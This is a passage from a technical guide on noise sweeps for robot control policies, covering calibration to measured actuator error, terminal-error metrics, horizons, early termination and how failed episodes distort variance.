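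The average errors were at most 0.004 m/s forward or sideways, but this doesn't rule out a predictable shortfall, because the commands were symmetric and shortfalls in opposite directions would cancel in the average. Truong and colleagues report that the tracking error grows with the commanded velocity, and they don't describe removing the part that could be predicted from the command. If Spot fell short of every command by 10 per cent, the shortfall alone would have a standard deviation of 0.029 m/s, and the random part of the forward error would have a standard deviation of 0.046 m/s instead of 0.054.

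Truong and colleagues also measured displacement errors under random movement commands, and found standard deviations of 0.097 m forward and 0.139 m sideways. These are roughly twice what we would expect from the velocity errors. If each movement lasted one second, a constant error of 0.054 m/s would displace the robot by only 0.054 m. The gap is probably because the robot needs time to reach a new velocity, and a velocity reading at the end of the second misses the distance lost at the start. Much of that loss should be predictable from the previous command.

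The difference matters for a sweep because Truong and colleagues' simulator moves the robot by multiplying velocity by time. Reproducing the full displacement error over one-second steps would require forward noise of 0.097 m/s, or 0.19 of the limit, compared with 0.11 from the velocity measurement. The sideways figures are 0.28 and 0.13 of the limit. Until someone separates out the predictable part of the error, it is sensible to treat each pair as a range and test the policy at both ends.

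Truong and colleagues used the velocity noise for training, not for a sweep. All their policies trained in this simulator, with or without the noise, reached the goal in all 15 real-world episodes per condition. Those trained with the noise took somewhat more direct routes, scoring 88 to 89 out of 100 for path efficiency, compared with 83 for a comparable policy trained without it. That is encouraging, but we can't determine from 15 episodes with no failures whether the noise level was right.

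These figures don't apply to every policy on the same robot. The policy that Miller and colleagues trained for Spot outputs joint targets 50 times a second. Its output is multiplied by 0.2 to give an angle in radians, and the joint has a stiffness of 60 N·m per radian. Noise of 0.1 on the output therefore changes the torque by 1.2 N·m, about 1 per cent of the 97 N·m limit they fitted for the knee. For the navigation policy, the same noise is an error of 10 per cent of top speed.

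The model Miller and colleagues describe does not include random actuator noise. It covers delay, friction and torque limits, which are all predictable, and Spot's motors correct their torque using built-in torque sensors. To find the friction and some of the limits, they ran the robot and the simulator through the same commands and adjusted eight parameters until the distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and actions were as similar as possible. A tester who can't log the executed torque could fit σ the same way, as a ninth parameter. The fitted value would probably include some sensor noise and other mismatches, so it would be safer to treat it as a rough estimate than as a measurement of the motor.

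### Mirror motors in an optics laboratory

The motors in Richtmann and colleagues' experiment are harder to measure because no sensor measures their final positions. Four motors tilt two mirrors to steer a laser beam into an optical fibre, and an action of 1 commands a motor to move 6000 steps. The only available measurement is the power of the light leaving the fibre.

Richtmann and colleagues measured one component of actuator error, the *dead zone*, which is the number of commanded steps that produce no change in power. They drove a motor a long way out and back, reversed it, and counted the steps until the power changed by more than the measurement error. They repeated this 100 times for each of four motors. The distribution of dead zones differed between motors, although all four were the same model.

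In the simulation, every action loses a number of steps drawn at random from these records and multiplied by a noise factor. A factor of 0 means perfect motors, and a factor of 1 should make the simulation comparable to the laboratory. Drawing from recorded values keeps the shape of the measured distribution, which a fitted Gaussian could lose. But the draws only shorten actions, so raising the factor increases the systematic loss as well as the random spread.

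Richtmann and colleagues trained new policies at each noise factor from 0 to 3, so this isn't a noise sweep of a fixed policy, but it does show why a measured reference point is useful. When the goal was to get 85 per cent of the light into the fibre, learning at factor 1, the noise measured in the laboratory, went almost as well as with perfect motors, and only factors 2 and 3 clearly slowed it or lowered the return. When the goal was 90 per cent, the curve for factor 1 was already close to those for 2 and 3. The laboratory noise was therefore mild for one goal and serious for a slightly stricter one. If we didn't know which factor matched the laboratory noise, we would only know that more noise makes learning harder.

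However, factor 1 may not match the laboratory. The procedure measures the dead zone just after a reversal, where it should be largest, but the simulation subtracts it from every action, including repeated moves in the same direction. The measured dead zone may also include some real movement, because small mirror movements hardly change the power when the beam is perfectly aligned. For the most sensitive motor, Richtmann and colleagues' fitted curve implies that about 1700 steps of real movement change the power by only 1 per cent. Both effects would make factor 1 harsher than the laboratory. But the motors also lose steps and make other positioning errors that the team could not measure, and these would make factor 1 too mild.

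The noise model has some indirect support, since a policy that trained first in the noisy simulation and then in the laboratory reached higher returns than one whose simulation had perfect motors. A stronger check, which works for any robot, would be to run one fixed policy in the laboratory and in simulation at several noise factors, then find the factor at which the results agree. If the real results vary more than the simulated ones at the noise level assumed to be realistic, the noise model is missing something.

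### Ranges that end too low or go too high

Suppose an episode counts as a success if the device from the linear loop is within 0.3 of zero at step 50. The realistic noise level is σ = 0.1, but the sweep ends at 0.03. Over that range, both the policy with k = 0.5 and the gentle one with k = 0.1 succeed in practically every episode, so the plot shows two flat lines at 100 per cent. At the realistic level, the policy with k = 0.5 succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes and the one with k = 0.1 in 81 per cent. The plot is accurate, but it doesn't show this difference because it covers only noise levels that both policies handle easily.

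A flat performance curve is evidence of robustness to actuator error only if the sweep includes a realistic noise level. If a policy loses little performance up to σ = 0.3, that is useful evidence that it can tolerate a motor with an error of 0.1 in the same units and time step, but the sweep doesn't test whether it can tolerate an error of 0.5.

Ranges that go too high cause a different problem, because they reward behaviour that helps only under extreme noise. To see this in the linear loop, give the device a position sensor with a random error of 0.2. The settled variance becomes

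V = (σ² + 0.04k²)/(1 − α²)

As in the earlier comparison, motor noise favours a higher gain and sensor noise a lower one, so the best gain depends on σ. The gain with the smallest error is 0.39 at σ = 0.1 and 0.96 at σ = 1. The table shows what happens if we choose the gain at one σ and use it at the other.

| Gain | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39, best at σ = 0.1 | 0.160 | 1.27 |
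| 0.96, best at σ = 1 | 0.217 | 1.02 |

Choosing the gain at σ = 1 makes the error on the actual device about a third larger. It reduces the error at σ = 1, but both versions still exceed the permitted error of 0.3 there. Similarly, a walking robot might survive extreme noise by crouching and taking short steps, but it would then be slower and use more energy under normal conditions.

An average over the whole range has the same weakness. If seven of nine test levels are above anything the hardware produces, the average mostly reflects performance at those seven levels and can even reverse the ranking of policies.

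A workable grid for most purposes is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the realistic level. Five of the eight points run from zero noise to the realistic level, so the tester can see whether performance falls gradually or suddenly over that range. If the measurement gives a range, as it does for Spot, the tester can base the multiples on the upper end and add a point at the lower end.

### Testing beyond the realistic level

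Continuing past 1 is worthwhile because gears wear and joints loosen, so a measurement on a new robot may understate the error a year later. Measuring an old robot of the same type is better than guessing how much to add, but often none is available.

The original measurement may also have missed some of the actuator error. If the missing error is random and independent of the measured error, their variances add. A missing error as large as the measured one therefore raises σ by a factor of 1.41, and a test at twice the measured σ covers a missing error up to 1.73 times as large as the measured one. This is a reason to set the top of the noise range at 2 or 3 times the measured σ. The wider range doesn't cover a constant offset or a delay, which need separate tests.

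A sweep shows a safety margin only if it reaches the noise level at which the policy stops meeting its requirement. The margin of 2.6 calculated earlier for the policy with k = 0.5 assumed a realistic level of 0.1. If the true value is 0.15, the margin is only 1.7, so the margin should reflect the uncertainty in the measured noise level. Glossop and colleagues' rule of continuing until the policies fail works well for this, provided the plot also marks the realistic level. If the top of the range is many times that level, a few widely spaced points are enough to find the failure.

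The plot should show clearly where the measured region ends. One horizontal scale can give σ in physical units and a second can give multiples of the realistic level, with a shaded band for the measurement uncertainty. For Spot's forward velocity, the band would run from 0.054 to 0.097 m/s. The region to its right can be labeled "stress test, above measured actuator error", and the caption should give the reason for the upper limit, such as expected wear, a required margin or the point of failure. Where clipping has an effect, the caption should also give the executed noise. If the tester has no hardware measurement, the whole axis should be labeled "no hardware reference".

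## Terminal error at a fixed horizon and what it leaves out

Once the noise levels match real hardware, the tester has to decide what to plot against them. For tasks with a goal, a common choice is the *terminal error*, the distance between the state and the goal at the horizon. It can be in physical units, so the tester can compare it directly with a requirement, such as ending within 0.3 of zero. But the tester measures it only once, at the end of an episode, so it depends on the choice of horizon and can miss most of what the robot did before then.

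### Signed, absolute, root-mean-square and vector errors

For the device in the linear loop with k = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, let e be the position minus the goal at the horizon. Over many episodes, the mean signed error is 0 and the mean absolute error is 0.092. The root-mean-square (RMS) error, which is the square root of the average of e², is 0.115, equal to the standard deviation of e because the mean is 0.

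When there is no systematic offset, the mean signed error stays at zero however large σ becomes, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute and RMS errors both grow in proportion to σ. The mean signed error is therefore useful for detecting an offset, but it doesn't measure the effect of noise in this loop. The RMS error gives large errors more weight, so a few failed episodes can dominate it.

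When the state has several components, testers usually use the length of the error vector as the terminal error. If d independent components each have a standard deviation s and no offset, the RMS length is s√d. Three copies of the device would therefore have a combined RMS error of 0.20, although each is as accurate as before.

The error vector can also mix units. Yuan and colleagues calculate the RMS error over a whole trajectory. For cart-pole, they include the full state, which combines metres, radians and their rates. For quadrotor tracking, they include only the two position coordinates. A fast-swinging pole therefore raises the cart-pole error directly, while a quadrotor's speed affects its error only by changing its position.

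Some recent methods measure the distance in a learned model's internal representation, which has no physical units. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports this kind of final error beside the success rate, since the success rate doesn't show how far a failed attempt missed. For five of its methods, the error is between 93 and 285 on an arm-reaching task and between 9 and 70 on a block-pushing task. Each task has its own model, so the scales may not be comparable, and the larger errors don't show that reaching is harder.

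### A short horizon can hide an unstable loop

For a device that starts at zero, the earlier formula gives the variance at the horizon T:

Var x(T) = σ²(1 − α²ᵀ)/(1 − α²)

At α = 1 nothing corrects the pushes, as in the earlier replay without feedback, so the variance is Tσ². The table compares this case with the gentle policy (α = 0.9) and with a policy that moves the device slightly away from zero (α = 1.02).

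| Horizon | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.15σ | 3.2σ | 3.5σ |
| 50 steps | 2.3σ | 7.1σ | 12σ |
| 100 steps | 2.3σ | 10σ | 36σ |

The unstable loop has almost 16 times the error of the stable one after 100 steps, but only 1.6 times after 10. The loops with α = 1 and α = 1.02 differ by 10 per cent after 10 steps. With 100 episodes each, the standard error of that difference is also about 10 per cent, so the tester couldn't tell them apart. Testing more noise levels wouldn't help, because σ multiplies all three errors equally.

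The tester can fix this by repeating the sweep at several horizons and plotting the error against time. If the task and the policy don't depend on the time remaining, one set of long episodes is enough, since the tester can read the error at steps 10, 20, 50 and 100 of the same runs. *MimicAll* (2026), which tests one policy on many humanoid bodies, evaluates its policies at three horizons. The longest horizon should be at least as long as the robot will run between resets.

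Doubling the horizon gives a simple test for instability. Since 1 − α⁴ᵀ = (1 − α²ᵀ)(1 + α²ᵀ),

Var x(2T)/Var x(T) = 1 + α²ᵀ

The ratio is below 2 for a stable loop, exactly 2 at α = 1, and above 2 for an unstable loop. For the three loops in the table, it is 1.12, 2 and 2.49 when the horizon goes from 10 to 20 steps. For the unstable loop, it is 8.2 when the horizon goes from 50 to 100 steps, which would be large enough to detect with a few dozen episodes.

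The test assumes white noise and a common starting state. If the noise is correlated over time, successive pushes tend to go in the same direction, and the variance of a stable loop can more than double at first, so the shorter of the two horizons has to be much longer than the noise's correlation time. Mechanical limits have the opposite effect. A cart that hits the end of its track can't move further from the goal, so its error stops growing even though the policy has lost control.

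Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, plot the error against time for policies that steer robots along a path. They divide every error by the error at the start of the run, so each curve begins at 1. For a flying robot, they also fit a straight line from that point, and its slope shows whether the error tends to shrink or grow. The division makes runs with different starting errors comparable, but in a noise sweep, an ordinary push can produce a huge normalised error in a run that starts very close to the path.

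A short horizon can also make a good policy look bad. If the device starts at 1 instead of 0, the gentle policy's average error without noise is still 0.35 after 10 steps, but falls to 0.005 after 50. A tester who stops at 10 steps could mistake the 0.35 for a lasting inaccuracy when the device is still approaching the target.

### The error floor

Some of the error at σ = 0 doesn't go away with time. An arm may sag under its own weight, or a learned policy may bring the robot to rest slightly beside the goal. The terminal error that remains at σ = 0 is the *error floor*, b. If the noise adds a random error with standard deviation cσ and leaves the offset unchanged, the RMS error is

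E(σ) = √(b² + c²σ²)

For a long horizon in the linear loop, c is 1.15 with k = 0.5 and 2.29 with k = 0.1. Suppose the policy with k = 0.5 has a floor of 0.02, and the gentle policy with k = 0.1 aims at the wrong point and has a floor of 0.3.

| σ | k = 0.5, floor 0.02 | k = 0.1, floor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.321 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.378 |
| 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.751 |

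The gentle policy has a larger error than the first policy at every noise level and is twice as sensitive to noise. Yet it looks far more robust on a plot of relative change, because its error grows by only 26 per cent between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1, while the first policy's error grows almost sixfold. The gentle policy's curve looks flat because the noise is small compared with the error it already has at σ = 0.

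The noise contributes as much to the error as the floor does when σ = b/c, which is 0.017 for the first policy and 0.13 for the gentle one. At half that noise level, the error is only 12 per cent above the floor. A tester who sees a flat curve should therefore check whether the sweep reached b/c before calling the policy insensitive to noise.

Plotting E² against σ² separates the two effects. The formula predicts a straight line with intercept b² and slope c². If the points bend away from a line, the noise has an effect besides adding spread, such as shifting the average action through clipping. The tester can also report the mean signed error and the standard deviation separately. With several goals, the tester has to do this for each one, because an arm that stops short of goals on both sides has offsets that cancel in the overall mean.

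Control engineers often remove an offset by making the command also depend on the sum of all past errors. Suppose a constant force pushes the device by 0.1 at each step. With k = 0.5 and no such sum, the device comes to rest at 0.2, where the correction balances the push. With the sum included, the device can't rest there, because the sum keeps growing until the error is zero.

*Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) applies this idea to learned policies. Giving the policy the accumulated error as an extra input improved its return from about −1000 to −100, with similar results for three network sizes. The proof that the system comes to rest exactly at the goal requires conditions, including stability, that this experiment did not enforce. If the extra input lowers the error floor, a noise sweep plotted as relative loss can make the improved policy look less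 robust, because the same noise is now large compared with the remaining error.

### What happens before the horizon

The next table covers 50 steps at σ = 0.1, with a permitted error of 0.3 and no floor. The percentages of episodes that never leave the permitted range are approximate.

| Policy | RMS terminal error | Inside at step 50 | Time inside | Never outside | RMS command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
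| k = 0.1 | 0.229 | 81% | 83% | 5% | 0.022 |
| k = 0.5 | 0.115 | 99% | 99% | 66% | 0.058 |
| k = 1.5 | 0.115 | 99% | 99% | 66% | 0.173 |

With k = 0.5, the device is inside the range at the end of 99 per cent of episodes, but it leaves the range at some point in about a third of them. The policy therefore fails about one time in three if the limit marks the edge of a table, but only one time in a hundred if the device just has to be in position when a gripper closes at step 50. Which figure matters depends on the task, so the tester can't determine it from the terminal error.

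Studies of humanoid robots often evaluate the whole path. In *Ada-BFM* (2026), a robot tracks a motion successfully only if its average body-position error never exceeds 0.5 m during the sequence. *HIGenNTO* (2026) mostly uses conditions on the final state, but it adds a condition on maximum height for a task in which the robot steps onto a box and down again. Without that condition, a robot that stayed on the floor could pass by ending in the right posture.

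A constraint can conflict with accuracy. Yuan and colleagues set a tracking task in which the permitted region is narrower than the path the quadrotor must follow, so perfect tracking violates the constraint. In other experiments, they report the share of time a controller violates the constraints. A noise sweep should also report this share alongside the error, since a policy may keep its error low by violating a constraint.

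Terminal error also leaves out control effort. The policies with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 match in every error column of the table, but the second uses commands three times as large. On a real robot, larger commands could cause more heat and wear, and they would reach the motor's limits at a lower noise level.

*GCImOpt* (2026), a method for training policies that reach a given goal, scores effort separately from success. Its evaluation counts successes, then calculates how far the cost of each successful run lies above the optimum for the same start and goal. The second measure can mislead under heavy noise because difficult episodes fail and drop out, so the average cost of the remaining runs can fall as the noise rises.

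A return combines error and effort into one number, so the ranking of policies depends on how the two are weighted. Suppose the penalty per step is x² + ru². In the settled linear loop, the policy with k = 0.5 has a lower penalty than the one with k = 0.1 if r is below 14 and a higher one if r is above 14. Changing r doesn't change how either device moves. To find out why a return fell, the tester has to log the error and effort terms separately.

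A low terminal error may also be a matter of timing. Suppose a badly damped policy makes the device swing between −1 and 1 around a target of 0, starting at 1, with a period of 40 steps. At step 50 the device passes through 0, so its terminal error is 0. Ten steps later it is at −1. Noise shifts the timing of the swing and scatters the endpoints, so the policy appears to lose accuracy that it never had. The RMS error over the last 40 steps reveals the swing, because it is 0.71 even without noise.

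Distance to the goal can also be a poor measure of how much of the task remains. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) describes a controller that chose actions by predicting the final distance to the goal in a model's internal representation. In one two-room test, it favoured actions that left the agent near a wall instead of taking it through the doorway, and the agent ended in the wrong room in 45.3 per cent of episodes. Straight-line terminal error would be small for an agent on the wrong side of the wall, even though it still had to go through the doorway.

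### Success rates depend on the rule

A success rate reduces these requirements to pass or fail, so it is easy to read but sensitive to the rule for passing. *SONIC-K1* (2026), a policy that makes a small humanoid copy recorded motions, has a success rate of 98.7 per cent if the robot only has to stay up, and 93.1 per cent if the error in foot position is also limited. The rule in *HumanTracker* (2026) checks the heights of the pelvis, ankles and wrists and the rotation of the pelvis, so a robot that drifts a metre sideways can still succeed.

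*Athena-WBC* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a curve of success rate against a common factor that multiplies all the error limits. For the device at σ = 0.1, the policy with k = 0.5 ends within 0.1 of zero in 61 per cent of episodes, and the policy with k = 0.1 does so in 34 per cent. The figures rise to 99 and 81 per cent within 0.3, and to 100 and 99 per cent within 0.6, where the two policies look practically equal. If the hardware sets a definite limit, the tester should use that limit, and the curve then shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

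### Runs that end early

Many simulators stop an episode when the robot falls, and on real hardware an operator may have to stop it. Stopping early can distort any score that averages over the executed steps, including the reward per step in the cart-pole study described earlier. Suppose one run's error grows by 0.1 per step, and the run ends after five steps, when the error reaches a safety limit of 0.5. Another run has a constant error of 0.4 for all 50 steps. The failed run has the lower average error, 0.30, because it ended before it could accumulate large errors.

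Scores like this are common. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) averages a humanoid's tracking errors over the frames before termination, and *HumanTracker* averages them over the executed part of each run. *Robot Motion Transition with a Human Motion Prior* (2026) does the same for both successful and failed runs, then gives every episode equal weight. All three also report success rates, which readers need to interpret the errors, because if noise makes a policy fail sooner, the average error can improve while the success rate drops sharply.

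Averaging only over successful runs has a similar effect. At σ = 0.1, the gentle policy succeeds (ends within 0.3 of zero) in 81 per cent of episodes, and the RMS terminal error of those episodes is 0.154. At σ = 1, it succeeds in only 10 per cent, but the RMS error of the successes is 0.173. Ten times the noise raises this error by only 12 per cent because the average excludes every episode with an error above 0.3. *SONIC-K1* averages its tracking error this way. This makes little difference on its main test set, where the success rate is above 97 per cent, but in a sweep that continues until the policy fails, the error curve would be close to meaningless.

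Cho and colleagues correct for two causes of short runs. In their simulations, some reference paths are shorter than others, so they sum the errors and multiply by L_max/L, where L is the length of the run and L_max is the longest possible length. This correction is fair when the path itself is short. In their flight tests, leaving the safety zone triggered an immediate abort, so they multiplied by L_max/L a second time. The table applies both rules to the two example runs but omits the division by the starting error.

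| Score (lower is better) | Failed after 5 steps | Completed 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average over executed steps | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sum of errors | 1.5 | 20 |
| Sum × L_max/L | 15 | 20 |
| Sum × (L_max/L)² | 150 | 20 |
| Average, last error held to step 50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The completed run ranks first only under the last two rules. Even the squared factor penalizes a late failure only weakly. A run that fails after 45 steps with an average error of 0.3 scores 16.7, which still beats the completed run. Cho and colleagues therefore also report the percentage of the path that the robot completed, and plot it against the error. Their method did best on both measures in the flight tests, so its first place there doesn't depend on the choice of penalty.

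When a run is stopped because its error passed a limit, its last recorded error can't be much larger than that limit. If the tester uses that value as the terminal error, the curve levels off at high noise, where nearly every run hits the limit, as if the policy had stopped getting worse.

### Rewards for stopping

When the metric is return, the effect of early termination depends on the sign of the reward. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learn to imitate recorded movements, a character that falls receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. This penalizes falling if all rewards are positive, but if the reward is a negative cost, zero is the best possible value and falling early avoids further losses. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns about combining early termination with negative costs, and suggests a penalty on termination or an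 *alive bonus*, a fixed reward for every step before failure.

The alive bonus penalizes falling, but it also mixes survival with performance in a single score. Over a full episode it adds 1000 points for the simulated Hopper and Walker and 5000 for a humanoid, according to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021). If noise makes a Hopper fall halfway through, the return loses 500 points from the bonus alone. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) left the bonus out of its tests so that it could fairly compare policies trained with different bonuses. In a noise sweep, the tester can plot survival time and the return without the bonus as separate curves.

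The driving simulator CARLA scores a policy by multiplying the fraction of the route it completes by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) showed that stopping the car on purpose can raise this score on long routes. Suppose infractions occur at a constant rate and the penalty factor falls to q by the end of the route. The score after a fraction r of the route is then rqʳ. If q is below 0.37, this score peaks before the end of the route, at r = −1/ln q. With q = 0.1, finishing the route scores 0.10, while stopping after 43 per cent of it scores 0.16.

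*PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score on long routes to avoid this effect. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard changed the penalty formula to reward full completion. Under the older formula, noise that made a bad driver stop could have raised its score.

### A puzzling pair of cart-pole results

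One result in the supplement to Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole study looks like an effect of shortened episodes. They changed the cart-pole's physical parameters and measured the RMS error of an ordinary PPO policy and of three PPO policies trained with randomly varied pole lengths and masses.

| Training | Parameters × 1.5 | Parameters × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no variation | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| PPO, small variation | 11.4 | 6.1 |
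| PPO, medium variation | 0.33 | 5.1 |
| PPO, large variation | 0.18 | 3.6 |

For the ordinary policy, multiplying the parameters by 8 appears to be a much milder change than multiplying them by 1.5. Dividing the return by episode length can't directly cause this, because this table gives the RMS error. But an RMS error is usually also averaged over executed steps, so runs that end sooner could still lower it. Whether that happened here can only be inferred, because Glossop and colleagues give no episode lengths, and Yuan and colleagues, who built the simulator, don't explain how the RMS error is computed for a shortened run.

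In the table, the error falls only for the two policies that were already failing at 1.5, while the two that coped at 1.5 have higher error at 8, as one would expect. The large errors therefore probably reflect how a failed run unfolds and are a poor measure of control quality.

Shortened episodes are one possible explanation. Another is that a failed run may accumulate less error in the same number of steps, because a cart with eight times the mass accelerates much less under the same force and a longer pole falls more slowly. An error of 17 is surprisingly large for a run that stopped as soon as the pole tipped over, which suggests that at least some runs continued after that. Recording the episode lengths and plotting the error against time would distinguish between the two explanations.

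The same uncertainty affects a result on action noise. In the quadrotor task, Glossop and colleagues found that policies did better with larger action noise. The effect was most visible for a policy trained to improve its worst outcomes and tested on light quadrotors, which are the hardest to control. Before concluding that noise helps, a tester would have to rule out that the noisier runs ended sooner.

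### Scoring failed episodes

In simulation, it is usually best to keep the episode running after a failure. *HIGenNTO* records when a run meets a termination condition but lets it continue to the last frame. If runs stopped at failure, a policy that fails early would be scored almost entirely on the easy opening of each motion. Continuing also gives every run a terminal error, although after a fall this error partly reflects how the robot happened to slide. *MimicAll* instead averages the error up to the first tracking failure, but reports it with the fraction of the motion tracked by then and the share of complete runs in which the robot never fell.

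On hardware, the tester often has to stop a failing run. The following rules keep such runs from improving the score:

1. Fix the horizon and the definition of failure before the sweep, and count every episode that started.
2. Divide a sum of rewards or errors by the planned number of steps, whatever the actual length of the run.
3. Give each missing step a value at least as bad as any the policy could earn by continuing. With positive rewards this can be zero, but with costs it has to be the largest possible cost.
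4. For terminal error, count a failure as worse than every completed run and report the median. This needs no invented number as long as fewer than half of the runs fail.
5. At every noise level, show the failure rate and the times of failure beside the error, and state whether the error includes the failed runs.

The third rule requires the tester to choose a penalty, and a larger penalty gives failures more weight relative to accuracy. If two reasonable penalties rank the policies differently, the tester should report both rankings, because the order then depends on how much worse a fall is considered than an inaccurate run.

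## Reading growth in variance past a threshold

Plots of noise sweeps usually show the spread across episodes as error bars or a shaded band. Often the band is narrow at low noise and widens sharply beyond some σ. The policy may be losing control at that point, but the scale of the axis, a handful of failed episodes or a long horizon can produce the same picture. The tester can usually tell these causes apart with data already in the log, or with a few extra runs.

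### Ordinary scaling

For the gentle policy with k = 0.1, the settled variance of the device's position is 5.26σ². Raising σ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.053 to the variance, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.263, five times as much. On linear axes, the curve stays near zero and then seems to rise sharply at a threshold, but the location of that threshold depends on the range of the plot. If the tester extends the sweep from 0.3 to 3, the curve has the same shape and the apparent threshold moves up tenfold.

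Dividing the variance by σ² gives 5.26 at every noise level, which removes the effect. On logarithmic axes the same data form a straight line with a slope of 2. The rule also holds for a stable linear loop with many components. *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) gives the corresponding sum for that case. The noise covariance appears once in every term, so doubling the amplitude of all the noise quadruples every variance.

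This test works on a physical error but can mislead on a return. *Policy Evaluation in Distributional LQR (Extended Version)* (2024) examines the return of a linear loop with a quadratic cost, and shows that it contains a term quadratic in the noise. The variance of such a term grows as σ⁴. Suppose the device starts at 1 with k = 0.5, and the score is the sum of its squared errors over 50 steps. The variance of the score is then approximately

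2.4σ² + 290σ⁴

The first term comes from noise that disturbs the approach from 1 to 0, and the second from the noise alone. They are equal at σ = 0.09. On logarithmic axes, the slope is close to 2 below that level and approaches 4 above it, so raising σ from 0.03 to 0.3 multiplies the variance by almost 1,100, instead of the 100 that a constant slope of 2 would give. The feedback works equally well on both sides of σ = 0.09, even though the plot bends there.

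### A mixture of successes and failures

When some episodes fail, most of the spread may come from the gap between the failed and the successful ones. If a fraction p of the episodes fail, and the average scores of the two groups differ by Δ, the variance is

(1 − p)V_s + pV_f + p(1 − p)Δ²

where V_s and V_f are the variances within the successful and the failed group. Suppose successful episodes score 1000 on average and failed ones 200, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group.

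| Episodes that fail | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1000 | 20 |
| 1% | 992 | 82 |
| 10% | 920 | 241 |
| 50% | 600 | 400 |
| 90% | 280 | 241 |
| 100% | 200 | 20 |

One failure in a hundred episodes quadruples the spread of returns but hardly changes the mean. The spread is largest when half the episodes fail and shrinks as more fail, so a band that narrows at high noise may mean that every episode is failing.

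A histogram of the returns at each noise level shows the two groups. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, summarize it with one number, the *left-tail probability*, which is the share of returns between zero and half of the most common return. They use the most common return as the reference because the mean can fall between the groups, where there are no episodes, as it does at 600 in the table. In a noise sweep, the tester should use the reference from σ = 0 at every noise level. Otherwise, once most episodes fail, the failing return becomes the most common one and the left-tail probability drops back to zero.

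Rahn and colleagues perturbed the policy's parameters rather than its actions, but their method of examining failures also works for action noise. They plotted the cumulative reward of a failing run against that of a successful one. Nearly all the curves followed the diagonal at first, meaning both runs earned reward at the same rate, and many then turned abruptly horizontal when one robot made a misstep. In a noise sweep, an abrupt turn suggests separate failures, while a gradual departure from the diagonal suggests control that is worse throughout the run.

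The supplement to Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole study contains a probable example. PPO's RMS error was 0.179 ± 0.092 without disturbances and 2.531 ± 5.961 under combined observation and action noise. An error can't be negative, so a symmetric spread of 6 around 2.5 is impossible. If the second figure is a standard deviation, we can also calculate how bad the worst run must have been. Let m be the mean, s the standard deviation and M the largest error. Each squared error is at most M times the error itself, so averaging gives m² + s² ≤ Mm, and therefore

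M ≥ m + s²/m = 16.6

At least one run had an error about 90 times the undisturbed average. That is close to PPO's errors in two tests it clearly failed, which were 17.3 with the larger physical parameters discussed earlier and 20.6 under a tapping force on the pole.

A mix of good runs and failures reproduces the published figures well. Under the same combined noise, the PPO policy trained with the widest variation in its physical parameters had an error of 0.347. If PPO's good runs had an error of 0.35, then three failures with an error of 18.5 in 25 episodes would give a mean of 2.53 and a standard deviation of 5.9. No run would then have had an error near the mean. However, the supplement doesn't define the ± figure, and the count of 25 episodes comes from the main experiments. If the ± figure covers several trained policies, the failures could all come from one bad policy, in which case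 the spread would reflect unreliable training. A histogram of errors for each training seed would show whether they do.

The spread also doesn't always increase with the severity of these tests. It is 0.09 without disturbances, 5.96 under the combined noise and 2.88 with the larger parameters, although the last test has by far the highest average error.

A failed group can look good on one measure. *SafeExplorer* removed part of the training method in one experiment, and nine of ten training seeds on HalfCheetah ended with a negative return. The collapsed policies rarely fell, but only because they barely moved, so their low number of falls was not evidence of safety. The histogram therefore has to show the return or the distance covered as well as the failures.

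### Rare escape from the recoverable region

Suppose the device from the linear loop stands on a table with edges at −0.3 and 0.3 and can't return once it has fallen off. With k = 0.5 and σ = 0.079, the chance of falling at any one step is about 0.001. If h is this chance, the probability of having fallen by step T is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

which is 10 per cent at step 100 and 63 per cent at step 1,000. The policy and the noise are the same in both cases. The next table gives approximate figures for other noise levels.

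| σ | Chance of falling per step | Fallen by step 100 | Fallen by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.000015 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.07 | 0.0002 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.08 | 0.0011 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.0084 | 57% | 100% |

If the tester defines the threshold as the σ at which 10 per cent of episodes fail, the threshold falls from 0.080 for a horizon of 100 steps to 0.067 for 1,000 steps and 0.059 for 10,000.

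*Exit-time theory* explains why the failure rate rises so steeply. The physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated in 1940 how long random motion takes to carry a particle out of an energy well, and the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell later developed a general theory for systems with weak noise. The noise has to push the system from its resting point to the edge against the feedback. Many sequences of draws could do this, and the probability density of a sequence is proportional to exp(−½Σε²), so the sequence with the smallest sum of squares dominates. In the linear loop with an edge at distance R, that smallest sum is R²(1 − α²)/σ². The expected time to escape therefore grows roughly as

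exp(R²(1 − α²)/(2σ²))

For the device in the table, the exponent is 0.034/σ². Reducing σ from 0.08 to 0.07 should make escapes five times rarer, and the table shows a slightly larger reduction. The threshold appears where the failure rate becomes high enough that a batch of episodes is likely to contain failures, and nothing in the loop itself changes at any particular σ.

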